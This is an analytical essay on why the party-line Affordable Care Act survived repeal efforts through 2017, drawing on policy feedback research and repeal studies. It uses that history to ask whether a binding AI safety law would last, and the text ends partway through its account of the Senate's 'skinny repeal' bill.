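# The survival of the Affordable Care Act as evidence on whether party-line laws last, and what it implies for an AI safety law

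## What the law does and how one party passed it

The Affordable Care Act (ACA), or Obamacare, is the largest change to health insurance in the United States since Congress created Medicare and Medicaid in 1965. It regulates private insurers, subsidises people who buy their own insurance, and extends public insurance to more poor adults. President Barack Obama signed it on March 23, 2010. No Republican in either chamber voted for the final bill, and the party spent the next seven years trying to repeal it. It is still law as of December 2026. *The Affordable Care Act 101*, by the health policy research group KFF, reports that about 14 to 16 percent of Americans had no insurance in the years before the ACA passed. By 2023 the figure was 7.7 percent, a record low.

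### The parts and how they depend on each other

Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer. The rest must buy it themselves or qualify for a public programme. Before the ACA, insurers in most states could turn away a buyer with diabetes or a past cancer, or charge that person more. The law ended this with two rules. "Guaranteed issue" requires insurers to sell to anyone, whatever their health. "Community rating" forbids them to charge sick people more. Premiums may vary only with place, family size, tobacco use and age, and the oldest adults pay at most three times what the youngest do.

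Several states had tried these two rules in the 1990s. Healthy people waited until they fell ill to buy insurance, so premiums rose, more healthy people dropped out, and insurers eventually left the market. Economists call this a death spiral. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted that history in *King v. Burwell* (2015), a case about the ACA's subsidies, and credited Massachusetts with the remedy. In 2006 the state combined the two rules with a requirement that people buy insurance and with tax credits that helped them afford it, and Congress copied that combination in the ACA.

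The requirement to buy insurance is called the individual mandate. Once fully phased in, the penalty for going without insurance was $695 a year for an individual and up to $2,085 for a family, or 2.5 percent of household income if that was more. The law exempted anyone for whom insurance would cost more than about eight percent of income.

The law helps with cost through the premium tax credit, a federal subsidy that lowers monthly premiums by capping what the buyer pays. The credit equals the price of a "benchmark" plan (the second-cheapest plan in the mid-level, or "silver", tier) minus a set share of the buyer's income. KFF gives an example on the 2025 scale in which a person earning $37,650 owes four percent of income, or $1,506 a year. If the benchmark plan costs $6,000, the credit is $4,494. If the price rises to $7,000, the credit rises to $5,494 and the buyer still pays $1,506. For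 people who get the credit, the Treasury therefore covers most of a price increase. The original scale was less generous. People at the poverty level owed about two percent of income, those at three to four times that level owed nearly ten percent, and anyone with a higher income got no credit.

People claim the credit on a marketplace, a regulated exchange where insurers offer plans that meet the law's standards. Each state can build its own, and the federal government runs one in any state that declines. Buyers with low incomes also get smaller deductibles and copayments if they choose a silver plan. Under the law, the federal government was to reimburse insurers for these "cost-sharing reductions", but Congress never appropriated the money, which gave a later administration grounds to stop the payments.

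For the poorest adults, the law expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme that states and the federal government fund together. The expansion covers adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the poverty level, and the federal government pays 90 percent of the cost. Congress meant it to cover poor adults in every state, so it started the law's tax credits at the poverty level. But the Supreme Court made the expansion optional for states in 2012, and by early 2025 forty states and the District of Columbia had adopted it. In the remaining states, about 1.4 million people earn too much for Medicaid and too little for a credit.

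The drafters aimed to pay for all this without adding to the deficit. They slowed the growth of Medicare payments to hospitals and to private Medicare plans, and they taxed high earners' investment income, insurers, drug companies, makers of medical devices and expensive employer plans (the "Cadillac tax"). Some of the savings came from bargains with the affected industries, which Cannan (2013) describes in *A Legislative History of the Affordable Care Act*. Drug makers committed $80 billion towards cheaper medicines and the cost of reform, in return for a promise that the government would neither negotiate drug prices nor allow imports from Canada. Hospital associations agreed to $155 billion in savings. Insurers offered to stop charging sick people more if everyone had to carry insurance. Several large industries therefore had a stake in the bill's terms before it reached the floor.

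The law's designers thought its parts depended heavily on one another. An early projection in the Center for American Progress' *Health Care Reform Is a Three-Legged Stool* was that the full law would newly cover 32 million people by 2019, that the law without its mandate would cover fewer than 7 million, and that the insurance rules alone would cover no one extra. The Supreme Court reasoned the same way in 2015. It noted that without the credits, so many people would fall under the eight-percent exemption that the mandate would also lose most of its force, leaving only the insurance rules intact.

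The law has fared better than that projection. Congress cut the mandate penalty to zero from 2019, and the uninsured rate reached a record low four years later. Larger tax credits, in force from 2021, account for part of this, so it isn't a clean test of the mandate. But the law as a whole evidently did not depend on the mandate. EconoFact's *Health Insurance Without the Individual Mandate* reports that newer thinking gives more weight to the credits. The Medicaid expansion, to which KFF attributes most of the gain in coverage, can work without the mandate or the marketplaces.

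### How the bill passed

Democrats did seek Republican votes. Obama set broad goals and left the details to Congress. Max Baucus, the Montana Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, convened a "gang of six" made up of three Democrats, including himself, and three Republicans. The group met 31 times between June and September 2009, for a total of 63 hours, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *The Numbers on a Full and Transparent Process* (2009), which is Baucus's own defence of his conduct. Chuck Grassley, the group's senior Republican, opposed a "public option" (a government-run insurance plan that would compete with private ones) and a penalty on employers who did not offer coverage, according to KFF Health News' *What The 'Gang Of Six' Wants From Health Bill*. On September 16 Baucus presented his draft alone. Salon's *The loneliness of Max Baucus* (2009) quoted him as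 saying, "No Republican has offered his or her support at this moment."

The draft had no public option. In October the committee approved it 14–9, with the support of one Republican, Olympia Snowe of Maine. Hers was the first Republican vote in favor during the debate, according to Roll Call's *Baucus the Man in the Middle* (2009).

Critics of the Democrats say the party then wasted this opening. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, included a public option in the bill he took to the floor, and The Week's *When Harry Reid killed bipartisan health care reform* argues that this left Republicans with no stake in the law. Events support only part of this charge. Reid did choose to satisfy his own party first, but he dropped the public option in December because Joe Lieberman and Ben Nelson, two senators in his caucus, opposed it. Even then, no Republican supported the bill, including Snowe.

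Reid needed sixty votes because a Senate minority can prolong debate on most bills indefinitely (a filibuster), and ending debate takes sixty of the hundred senators. Democrats had 58 seats and the support of two independents, so any one of the sixty could block the bill. Several used that power. Lieberman also blocked a plan to let people aged 55 to 64 buy into Medicare. Nelson obtained limits on abortion coverage, and his state of Nebraska got extra Medicaid money, as did Louisiana. The Senate passed the bill 60–39 on December 24, 2009, with every Republican present voting no.

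The House had passed a different bill in November, and Democrats expected to negotiate a common text. On January 19, 2010, Massachusetts elected a Republican, Scott Brown, to the late Edward Kennedy's seat. That left Democrats with 59 votes, too few to get an amended bill through the Senate.

They used reconciliation, a budget procedure dating from 1974 that limits Senate debate to twenty hours, so that a simple majority can pass a bill. The "Byrd rule" lets senators strike out provisions that have no real bearing on the budget. Reconciliation can therefore be used for taxes and subsidies, but not for most rules on how insurers must behave. House Democrats had insisted that the budget resolution of spring 2009 allow for reconciliation, against the wishes of Senate colleagues who feared that it would spoil any chance of a deal with Republicans.

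The plan had two steps. On March 21, 2010, the House passed the Senate's bill unchanged, by 219–212. Thirty-four Democrats and all the Republicans voted against it. The House then passed a second bill that increased the first bill's subsidies and delayed the start of its Cadillac tax, among other changes. The Senate approved the second bill by 56–43 on March 25, the House agreed to some small corrections that evening, and Obama signed it on March 30. "The ACA" means the two statutes together.

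The law's drafting suffered from the way it was passed. No conference committee of the two chambers revised the main bill, and the Supreme Court later remarked on its "inartful drafting". *The Enactment of the ACA and the AHCA* (Blackman, 2017) quotes a passage in which Chief Justice John Roberts blamed work behind closed doors and the use of reconciliation. One loosely worded phrase about exchanges "established by the State" became the basis of the 2015 lawsuit.

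A party-line law is one that passes with the votes of one party and none, or almost none, from the other. The ACA is about as pure a case as Congress has produced on this scale. It also depended on an unusual majority. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, a study of three big repeal drives, doubt that Democrats would have had the Senate votes for so ambitious a bill without the banking collapse of September 2008. Even then, the sixtieth vote depended on a Minnesota seat that the party won by 0.01 percent after a seven-month recount. Such majorities rarely last, and Mayhew and Yan expect laws passed this way to meet a strong reaction once politics returns to normal.

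### Four years before the main benefits

The reaction came well before most of the benefits. Reid's bill delayed its main provisions until 2014, a year later than the House had planned, to stay under Obama's $900 billion ceiling. Budget officials count costs over ten years, so each year of delay took a year of subsidies out of the total. The provisions were also hard to stagger, since insurers could not safely accept every applicant until the mandate and the credits were in place. All three took effect on the same day in 2014, as Talking Points Memo's *5 Points On Why John Roberts Upheld Obamacare Subsidies* points out. A few smaller benefits began in 2010, such as the right of young adults to stay on a parent's plan until age 26.

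For almost four years, the law had many opponents, and few people would have lost their insurance if it had been repealed. In October 2010 only 42 percent of Americans viewed it favourably, according to the KFF polling that Dionne and Keeney (2025) review in *Obamacare's popularity is the Republicans' problem*. They blame much of its unpopularity on the ugly fight over passage. That November Republicans gained 63 seats and took the House, though unemployment was high and a president's party usually loses seats at midterm elections. The federal website crashed when enrolment opened on October 1, 2013, and a year later approval had fallen to 36 percent, shortly before Republicans won the Senate.

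The law survived in these years because Democrats held the presidency and, until January 2015, the Senate. From 2011 to 2014 the House voted repeatedly for full or partial repeal, and the Democratic Senate ignored those votes. In October 2013 House Republicans tried to use a spending bill to stop the law, which led to a government shutdown of more than two weeks, and they got almost nothing. From January 2015 Republicans held both chambers, and only Obama's veto stood in the way. In January 2016 Congress sent him a reconciliation bill that would have repealed much of the law. He vetoed it, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

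Republicans first had unified control (the presidency, the House and the Senate at once) in January 2017, three years after the main benefits began. *Is Obamacare Really Doomed?*, by Waddan, Rocco and Béland, reports that the share of people without insurance had fallen from 15.1 percent in 2009 to 9.4 percent in 2015. This timing makes the 2012 election look important. The Republican platform that year called for repeal, and a Republican president would have taken office eleven months before the first subsidised policy began. Democrats kept the Senate in 2012, so repeal would still have been difficult, but a hostile president could have done a great deal to stop the marketplaces from opening.

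### What counts as lasting

Whether the ACA has survived depends on which of three levels of durability is meant. The lowest is that the statute stays on the books, as the ACA has since 2010. The second is that the law keeps operating. In 2018, after the Trump administration had stopped the cost-sharing payments and many insurers had withdrawn or cut back, every county in the country still had at least one marketplace insurer. The most demanding level is that the law keeps its original generosity or strictness. The mandate clearly fails at this level, since the requirement remains in the statute but the penalty is zero.

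The third level needs a fixed baseline, which here is the law as passed in 2010. *50 populations whose lives are better thanks to the ACA*, a consumer guide, confirms that Congress enlarged the premium tax credits in 2021 and let the enlargement lapse at the end of 2025. Millions of buyers lost money as a result, but the enlargement was not part of the 2010 law.

There are three possible explanations for how much of the law survived. The first is its design. The law gave money and insurance to millions of people and paying customers to hospitals and insurers, which created a constituency of people and organisations that would lose from repeal and could act to prevent it. Dionne and Keeney take roughly this view. The second is that its opponents' task was hard. They had to agree on a replacement, find the votes for it and take the blame for what people lost. Waddan and colleagues lean towards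 this explanation. They judge that the ACA had weak political support, and argue that its market-based design, which borrowed from conservative ideas, split the Republicans who wanted to repeal it. The third is luck, in the timing of a few elections and the narrow failure of a repeal vote in the Senate in 2017.

The answers overlap, since a good design can make a law harder to repeal, but they have different implications for anyone hoping to pass another party-line law. An AI safety law here means a statute that places binding duties, such as testing, audits or incident reports, on developers of the most capable AI systems. It would not pay anyone a monthly subsidy. If the ACA lasted because repeal would have taken insurance from millions of people, an AI safety law would need another source of support. If it lasted because any party would find repeal hard to carry out, an AI safety law might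 be similarly protected even without a large public following. If the main cause was luck, the ACA is a poor guide to whether an AI safety law would last.

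## What theory and the history of repeals led people to expect

Many Democrats expected the ACA to become popular, and therefore safe, once people were using it. David Axelrod, an adviser to Obama, said in 2010 that as Americans became familiar with the law, they would be "very, very happy with it." Oberlander and Weaver (2015), in *Unraveling from Within?*, quote him as an example of this hope and cite Medicare as the precedent for it. Medicare was controversial before it passed in 1965, but five years later few politicians could imagine repealing it. Political scientists had a theory of how programs become this secure, and some had begun to count how often Congress repeals major laws. Most of this work predates the Republicans' chance at repeal in 2017, so it helps us judge how surprising the ACA's survival was.

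### How a law can build its own support

Political scientists call the effect of an existing law on later politics "policy feedback". Paul Pierson described the main ways it works in a 1993 essay, and *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer 2013) builds on that essay.

A pension or subsidy first gives people something to lose, and sometimes the resources to defend it. Andrea Campbell found that Social Security, the federal pension programme, helped make the elderly the most politically active age group in the United States. Organisations also adapt. A hospital that earns money from a programme uses that income to hire staff and build, and repeal would leave it with costs it could no longer cover. After some years, recipients feel entitled to the benefit, and politicians who dislike the programme leave it alone because they fear being blamed for taking it away.

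Social Security nearly failed to start this process. Congress passed it in 1935 and began collecting the payroll tax in 1937, but planned to pay no retirement benefits until 1942. A rival programme of aid for the elderly poor paid out at once and became more popular. In 1939 a Democratic Congress moved the first payments forward to 1940 and increased them, and in 1950 another Democratic Congress raised them again. Patashnik and Zelizer think these changes lasted because Dwight Eisenhower, the next Republican president, accepted the programme. Medicare started more easily because it was running within a year of passage.

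Some laws give each recipient too little to be worth defending. Model Cities, an urban programme of the 1960s, was meant for about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without adding money. No city received enough to fight for the programme, and it was merged into another funding stream a few years later.

Laws that restrain an industry for the public's benefit have a different weakness. Each citizen gains too little to organise, while the industry keeps its lobbyists and its interest in the subject. Some of these laws last anyway, such as the Clean Air Act and the 1978 deregulation of the airlines. The airline law abolished the agency that had shielded carriers from competition. Airlines then had to change their strategies, merge or close, and those that survived had adapted to the new rules. An AI safety law would resemble these laws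 more than Medicare.

The theory explains past successes better than it predicts new ones. Campbell observed that researchers had mostly studied programmes where feedback had occurred, which gives little indication of how often it fails to occur. The usual examples also began with much broader support than the ACA had. Most Republicans in both chambers voted for Social Security, and a narrow majority of House Republicans and almost half of Republican senators voted for Medicare.

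### How a law can weaken its own support

A law produces self-undermining feedback when its effects erode support for it. *Policy Feedback and the Politics of the Affordable Care Act* (Béland, Rocco and Waddan, 2019) draws on Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver's 2015 account of this process. A law may impose losses that its backers did not foresee, and groups that once supported it may turn against it. If the losses are visible and fall heavily on a few people, opponents can use them to persuade everyone else. Persistent problems also lead experts to work out alternatives, which opponents can then propose. Oberlander and Weaver add budget strain and administrative failure as causes. They caution that even severe problems are rarely enough to change a law, because American institutions let so many actors block change.

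Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 by large margins about a year after passing it. The law added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, and President Reagan agreed to it on condition that the elderly paid for it themselves. The richest were to pay up to $800 a year extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would owe the full $800, and support collapsed even among poorer people who stood to gain the most. The original bill had passed overwhelmingly with a Republican president's agreement, so broad support at the start does not guarantee that a law will last.

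Oberlander and Weaver placed the ACA somewhere between Medicare and the Catastrophic Coverage Act. It delivered large benefits, but through so many separate provisions that the people who gained had little sense of being one group. Its costs were easier to see. The mandate made the law look punitive, although the Congressional Budget Office expected only about 4 million people to owe the penalty in 2016. The law's Medicare savings let opponents tell the elderly that they were paying for other people's insurance. In late 2013 insurers cancelled policies that Obama had promised people they could keep. Oberlander and Weaver say polarisation made all this worse, because Republican politicians had a strong incentive to publicise the losses but not the gains.

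They also distinguished provisions that risked only their own repeal, such as the Cadillac tax, from those that could bring down the whole law, such as the mandate. They thought repeal of the tax on medical devices fairly likely, since it would raise only about $29 billion over ten years and the law could work without it. Congress did later repeal both taxes, and the rest of the law survived, as it survived the loss of the mandate's penalty. A large law can evidently lose its least popular parts without becoming easier to repeal, which scholars who treat the ACA as a single policy would miss.

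### What scholars forecast for the ACA

Lawrence Jacobs and Theda Skocpol made the most hopeful forecast, shortly after the law passed. As Béland and colleagues report, they expected even insurers that had not wanted the law to defend its new subsidies, and thought that people who gained coverage might mobilise at elections. They acknowledged that courts, hostile states and Republican victories could prevent this. The hoped-for growth in public support did not come while Obama was president. In May 2010, 41 percent of Americans viewed the law favourably and 44 percent unfavourably. In October 2016, both figures were 45 percent.

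Patashnik and Zelizer were more doubtful. They published in December 2013, just after the federal website's failed launch and before the main benefits began. They noted that people have trouble recognising tax credits and insurance rules as government help, and that many of the states that were supposed to run the programme wanted it to fail. They also worried about the party-line vote, because a losing party that is still angry has an incentive to keep fighting. In the law's favour, they noted that hospitals and insurers preferred the new system to the old one. They concluded that securing the law would take several more years and "most likely a Democratic victory in the 2016 presidential election".

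The law survived even though the Democrats lost that election, so Patashnik and Zelizer were too pessimistic on this point. But they had hedged, and they were right that the law would still be in danger in 2017.

Oberlander and Weaver came closer in early 2015. They wrote that the ACA's fate was still open, but they expected repeal to become harder each year, even if a Republican won in 2016, as more people gained insurance and the medical industry came to rely on the revenue. They also pointed out that Republicans had no credible alternative that avoided leaving many people worse off. This describes the Republicans' difficulties in 2017 well, but the forecast was loose, since repeal could become harder and still happen.

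By January 2017, Republicans were in control and the repeal process was under way. In *Fixes, not repeals, more typical for major legislation like Obamacare*, McDonough (2017) argued at the time that, historically, Congress usually amends major laws and seldom repeals them. He is a professor of public health who had worked in the Senate on the ACA's passage, so he had a stake in the answer.

Galvin and Thurston (2017), in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, wrote during the repeal attempt and were gloomier. They mainly disputed the idea that good policy wins elections. A policy can only do that if voters connect its benefits with the party that provided them, become attached to that party, and reliably turn out for it. They found little evidence for any of these steps. During Obama's presidency, Democrats lost 63 House seats, 11 Senate seats and almost 1,000 state legislative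 seats. They argued that the more closely voters associate a policy with one party, the more exposed it is to cuts, and that the ACA was therefore vulnerable to "significant revision or repeal".

The failure of repeal counts against that last conclusion but fits the rest of their argument well. They observe that people who like a policy usually want it to continue but feel no particular loyalty to the party behind it. Elderly Republicans, for example, defend Social Security without becoming Democrats. A law can therefore gain defenders while the party that passed it keeps losing elections. To survive, a party-line law needs enough people on the other side who would lose something if it were repealed, but its sponsoring party doesn't have to stay popular.

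Béland and colleagues wrote after the 2017 votes, so they were explaining a known result, and their account carries less weight as a test. They find that feedback differed by provision. The insurance rules, which were popular and built on existing regulation, quickly became established. The Medicaid expansion brought money to state budgets and hospitals, and several Republican governors defended it. The mandate never gained much support. Because the parts depended on each other, they were hard to repeal separately.

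To test the theory on votes, Béland and colleagues modelled how the 52 Republican senators voted on three repeal proposals. They used each senator's position on a left–right scale, the growth of marketplace enrolment in the senator's state, and whether the state had expanded Medicaid. On the proposal to repeal most of the law's coverage provisions without a replacement, the odds of voting yes were about one-ninth as high for senators from expansion states as for otherwise similar colleagues (coefficient −2.15, standard error 1.28, odds ratio about 0.12). That estimate is not statistically significant at the five percent level. Medicaid expansion had no clear effect on the other two votes, and enrolment growth had none on any of them. Ideology predicted two of the three votes much better. These results give the theory modest support, and only for Medicaid expansion. But 52 senators make a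 small sample, and the leadership had already adjusted its bills and offered extra money to keep the support of senators from expansion states, which would hide some of the effect.

### How often Congress repeals major laws

Scholars used to think that government programmes hardly ever end. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that even when Congress abolished an agency, its work usually continued elsewhere. Later studies with more data found that endings were more common. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal spending programmes and, as Patashnik and Zelizer report, estimated that a programme has about a one percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years. The risk slowly declines after about a decade, and it is higher when the party make-up of Congress differs from when the programme was created. At one percent a year, about seven programmes in a hundred would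 end within seven years, the ACA's age in 2017.

Jordan Ragusa found that among landmark laws passed between 1951 and 2006, the risk of repeal rose just after enactment and then fell. Laws passed under divided government, when neither party held both Congress and the presidency, lasted longer. The ACA looked vulnerable to repeal on both counts, because it was fairly young and one party had passed it under unified control.

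Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan come closest to testing whether opposition at passage shortens a law's life. Patashnik and Zelizer report two of their findings. The more members vote against a bill, the more likely a later Congress is to amend the resulting law. Laws made under unified government are also more likely to stay in their original form than laws made under divided government. The first finding suggests that the ACA was more likely to be amended because the House vote was nearly even, while the second suggests that it was less likely to be amended because it passed under unified government.

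The finding on unified government also seems to contradict Ragusa's, perhaps because Maltzman and Shipan study whether a law keeps its original form, while Ragusa studies whether Congress repeals it. Under divided government the parties have to compromise, so they may write laws that both later want to amend rather than repeal. A law passed under unified control could be more coherent and need fewer amendments, yet face a greater risk of repeal once the other party takes over. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require a study that tracks both amendment and repeal for the same set of laws.

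None of this isolates the effect of a party-line vote, because a bill can also pass narrowly when both parties are split. Patashnik and Zelizer thought it plausible that unanimous opposition from one party is worse for a law than the same number of opposing votes spread across both parties, but they added that "systematic data are lacking".

*Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2015) has the longest record of major repeals. It lists 89 between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years, found by searching old newspapers and reference works. The list includes the repeals of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and of several New Deal laws after Republicans won Congress in 1994. The risk of repeal falls as a law ages, but some of these laws had stood for sixty years when they were repealed.

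Ragusa and Birkhead then used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, to estimate how likely Congress is to repeal a law that has lasted so far and which conditions affect that likelihood. The two conditions with the largest effects were a united majority party and a long period out of power before that party won its majority. Each increased the effect of the other. Ragusa's summary on LegBranch, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, gives the example of 1995, when Republicans took both chambers after many years in the minority. In that situation, a one-standard-deviation increase in party unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208 percent, roughly tripling it. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

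In the model, repeal is also less likely when the House and Senate are far apart ideologically. It is more likely for tax laws than for most others, which fits the early loss of several of the ACA's taxes. The count leaves out court rulings, underfunding and expiry dates, so it measures only whether a law stays on the books, the lowest level of durability.

### The great repeal drives

Most repeals attract little public notice, but Mayhew and Yan look at laws that provoked a national campaign for repeal, whether or not it succeeded. They find these laws using a count that Ragusa and Birkhead compiled for their book *Congress in Reverse*, of *New York Times* articles since 1877 that mention both "Congress" and "repeal". Since 1900 the count has five tall peaks. One concerns foreign policy, and the other four concern three domestic disputes: Prohibition, the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which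 restricted labour unions, and the ACA.

Of Prohibition, Taft–Hartley and the ACA, only the ACA was a party-line law. Party seems to have played no part in how Congress handled Prohibition, and most House Democrats voted for Taft–Hartley although Republicans had written it. So votes from both parties do not prevent a repeal drive. Mayhew and Yan note that all three faced intense opposition that differed sharply between urban and rural states, and that all three passed partly because of a crisis. For Prohibition the crisis was the First World War, and for Taft–Hartley it was the strikes and shortages of 1945–46.

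The dispute over Prohibition then continued in the states. New York passed its own law to enforce Prohibition in 1921 and repealed it two years later. By 1926 state legislatures were spending eight times as much on enforcing fish and game laws as on enforcing Prohibition. Congress had expected the states to cooperate, and it made the same mistake with the ACA. Raymond Scheppach of the National Governors Association warned at a hearing that many states might decline to run insurance exchanges, but neither party followed up on his warning. Only fourteen states and the District of Columbia set up their own exchanges at first, and officials in 26 states sued to overturn the ACA.

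The states later became a source of support as well. Voters in Idaho, Nebraska, Utah and Maine approved the Medicaid expansion in referendums. After Congress removed the mandate's penalty, New Jersey, Vermont and the District of Columbia enacted mandates of their own. Mayhew and Yan conclude that in disputes like these a statute is "just a first draft", which states, courts and voters spend years revising. This describes the ACA better than the idea that a law either takes hold or dies, since a law can stay in force while what it does changes a good deal.

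Support for Prohibition fell through the 1920s, and in the Depression people expected a legal liquor industry to bring jobs and tax revenue. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and nine months later enough states had ratified it. The failed attempt to repeal Taft–Hartley is a closer precedent for 2017. Democrats won the presidency and both chambers in 1948 and treated the result as a mandate for repeal. They failed in 1949, largely because most members of each chamber had voted for the act two years before and still supported it.

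Supporters of a party-line law cannot count on that kind of protection. In 1949 many Democrats would have had to reverse their own votes. In 2017 no Republican had voted for the final ACA, and most had promised to repeal it. Any Republicans who saved the law would have to do so because of what had happened since 2010.

### Why the comparison is hard

Party-line laws are too rare for a good statistical comparison. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee find that majority parties in Congress seldom enact their priorities without votes from the other side. Most partisan bills fail, or their sponsors change them until some opponents agree.

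The few party-line bills that pass are unlikely to be typical. The ACA reached sixty votes only after many concessions. Without them it would probably have died in the Senate, and nobody could have observed how long it would last as law. The laws that pass therefore look more durable than partisan proposals in general. There is also a bias in the other direction. A party tends to oppose a bill unanimously when the bill is ambitious and burdens the party's supporters, and such laws would attract repeal campaigns even if a few opponents had voted for them. Some of the link that Maltzman and Shipan found between opposition and later amendment may therefore be due to what the laws do.

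Another difficulty is that many laws never face a serious test. Repeal usually requires the other party to win unified control, or at least majorities large enough to override a veto. A law whose opponents never win that much power counts as a survivor, whether or not anyone would have defended it. The ACA had not faced this test before January 2017, when Republicans took unified control.

### The odds in January 2017

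These studies put the ACA at higher risk than most laws of its age, but they give no single figure. Ragusa and Birkhead measure the pressure for repeal by counting the chambers a party did not control over the previous ten years. By that measure, the pressure was lower in 2017 than in 1995. In 1995 Republicans had gone all ten years without control of the House and eight without the Senate. In 2017 they had also gone eight years without the Senate, but only four without the House. The measure probably understates the pressure in 2017 because it ignores the presidency, and Obama's veto had been the last obstacle to repeal.

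The estimated chance of repeal depends heavily on which laws the ACA is compared with. If the ordinary risk is one percent a year and conditions in 2017 tripled it, as greater party unity did in the 1995 example, the chance of repeal over a two-year Congress would be about six percent. That is surely too low, because the one percent is an average over programmes that mostly had no organised opponents, while House Republicans had voted more than sixty times to repeal all or part of the ACA. Prohibition and Taft–Hartley are closer matches, and only Prohibition was repealed. But two cases are too few to estimate a probability, and Prohibition, unlike the ACA, had lost most of its public support by the time it ended.

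A sensible forecast would have fallen between these figures, with repeal a serious possibility but far from certain. Many commentators were more confident that repeal would succeed, and its failure shocked pundits, according to the publisher's description of *Congress in Reverse*. The failure was much less surprising given the historical record, so it is weaker evidence that the ACA had unusually strong defenders than the shock suggests. A party-line law with few defenders might also have survived, because repeal is difficult. Telling these explanations apart requires a closer look at the votes and at what the senators who decided them stood to lose.

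## The repeal attempt of 2017

Republicans started 2017 with 52 of the Senate's 100 seats. Under reconciliation they could lose two of their own senators and still pass a bill, because Vice President Mike Pence would break a tie. Over the next nine months they produced five main versions of repeal. The House passed one, the Senate rejected three in the last week of July, and Senate leaders dropped the fifth in September without a vote.

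### Why Republicans wanted repeal

Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, gave the party's reasons for repeal just after the last July vote failed. He blamed the law for "skyrocketing costs", fewer choices and collapsing markets, and said Republicans had promised in four straight elections to repeal it (Congressional Record, 2017). Many Republicans also objected on principle. *An oral history of Obamacare's 7 near-death experiences* (Scott, 2017) describes their view that the law was government overreach that infringed on personal liberty and free enterprise. Republican voters particularly disliked the mandate to buy insurance and the requirement that larger employers offer it. Repeal would also have cut taxes on high earners and insurers.

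The complaint about markets had some basis. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of bills for Congress, noted in May 2017 that premiums had been rising and that some areas had few insurers. It still expected the market to be stable in most places, because the tax credits shielded most subsidised buyers from the increases. It also said that insurers had reason to leave because they did not know whether the government would enforce the mandate, or whether it would keep reimbursing them for cost-sharing reductions. The new administration could have done something about both uncertainties.

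### The House bill

Speaker Paul Ryan's inner circle wrote the American Health Care Act, and House committees had little say in it. *Mercy and Malice* (Garlick 2018) describes the process from the office of a Democrat on one of those committees, which debated the bill for 27 hours and changed nothing of substance.

The bill would have ended the penalties for people without insurance and for large employers that offered none. It would have replaced the premium tax credits with ones that were generally less generous to the people then receiving help. Insurers could have charged the oldest adults five times what the youngest paid, up from three times. The bill would also have phased out the extra federal money for the Medicaid expansion and capped federal spending per person in the rest of Medicaid.

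On March 13 CBO estimated that 14 million more people would be uninsured in 2018 than under existing law, and 24 million more in 2026. Republicans disputed such figures. Ryan called a similar estimate for the Senate's bill "bogus" (KFF Health News, *Without Including Cruz Amendment, CBO Report Paints Incomplete Picture*).

Critics of the estimates reasonably argued that some of the early losses would have been voluntary, since CBO attributed most of the projected 2018 increase in the uninsured to the end of the mandate penalties. CBO probably also overestimated how many people would choose to drop their insurance, because coverage held up fairly well after Congress set the penalty to zero. The later losses are harder to dismiss because they would have come largely from Medicaid, as some states ended their expansions and others decided not to start one.

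Republican leaders scheduled a vote for March 24 and pulled the bill about ten minutes beforehand. Press coverage focused on the Freedom Caucus, a group of conservatives who thought the bill kept too much of the ACA. Garlick thinks moderates mattered more, because the conservatives would have been happy to vote no in public, while moderates didn't want to support an unpopular bill or defy the White House. Cancelling the vote spared them the choice. But the deal that revived the bill mainly gave conservatives what they wanted, so the leaders must have been short of conservative votes too.

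Tom MacArthur of New Jersey, who chaired a group of moderates, negotiated that deal with the Freedom Caucus. It let states obtain waivers from two federal rules. One set the minimum benefits a plan had to cover. The other, community rating, barred insurers from charging people according to their health, and states could waive it only for people who had let their coverage lapse. MacArthur's own group disliked the deal so much that it removed him as chairman.

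The House passed the revised bill by 217–213 on May 4, before CBO had estimated its effects, as PBS reported. CBO later estimated that the bill would leave 23 million more people uninsured in 2026. It expected about one-sixth of the population to live in states that used both waivers widely. In those states, people in poor health might eventually be unable to buy full coverage at close to existing prices.

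### Three votes in the Senate

McConnell also bypassed the committees. On June 22 Senate leaders published a replacement bill, the Better Care Reconciliation Act, broadly similar to the House's. CBO's *H.R. 1628, the Better Care Reconciliation Act of 2017* (2017) estimated that a revised version would leave 22 million more people uninsured in 2026. Medicaid spending on adults newly eligible under the ACA would fall from $134 billion to $17 billion that year.

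By mid-July McConnell did not have the votes for it. He still persuaded the Senate to open debate on July 25, by a vote of 51–50, with Pence breaking the tie. Collins of Maine and Murkowski of Alaska were the only Republicans opposed.

That evening the replacement bill failed 43–57. According to EY's *Senate defeats revised BCRA amendment, debate continues* (2017), it needed sixty votes rather than fifty because its latest text had no CBO estimate, which exposed it to an objection under the budget rules. Nine Republicans voted no, including moderates such as Collins and conservatives such as Mike Lee of Utah and Rand Paul of Kentucky.

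The next day the Senate voted on repeal without a replacement. The Obamacare Repeal Reconciliation Act would have ended the mandate penalties at once, and the Medicaid expansion and tax credits after about two years, a delay meant to give Congress time to agree on a replacement. It kept the rules that made insurers accept everyone and charge sick people no more than healthy people. In *H.R. 1628, Obamacare Repeal Reconciliation Act of 2017* (2017), CBO projected that 17 million more people would be uninsured in 2018 and 32 million more in 2026. Premiums for people buying their own insurance would roughly double by 2026, and by 2020 about half the population would live where no insurer sold such policies. The bill failed 45–55, with seven Republicans voting against it.

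McConnell then tried a much smaller bill, known as "skinny repeal". It would have ended the penalties under the individual and employer mandates and abolished a public health fund, according to *Amendment to Eliminate the Individual Mandate of the Affordable Care Act* (AFL-CIO, 2017), a union federation's notice opposing the bill. The tax credits, the Medicaid expansion and most of the insurance rules would have stayed. *Skinny repeal* (Ashok, 2017) reports that CBO had estimated, before the final text was ready, that such a bill would raise the number of uninsured people from 28 million to 44 million.

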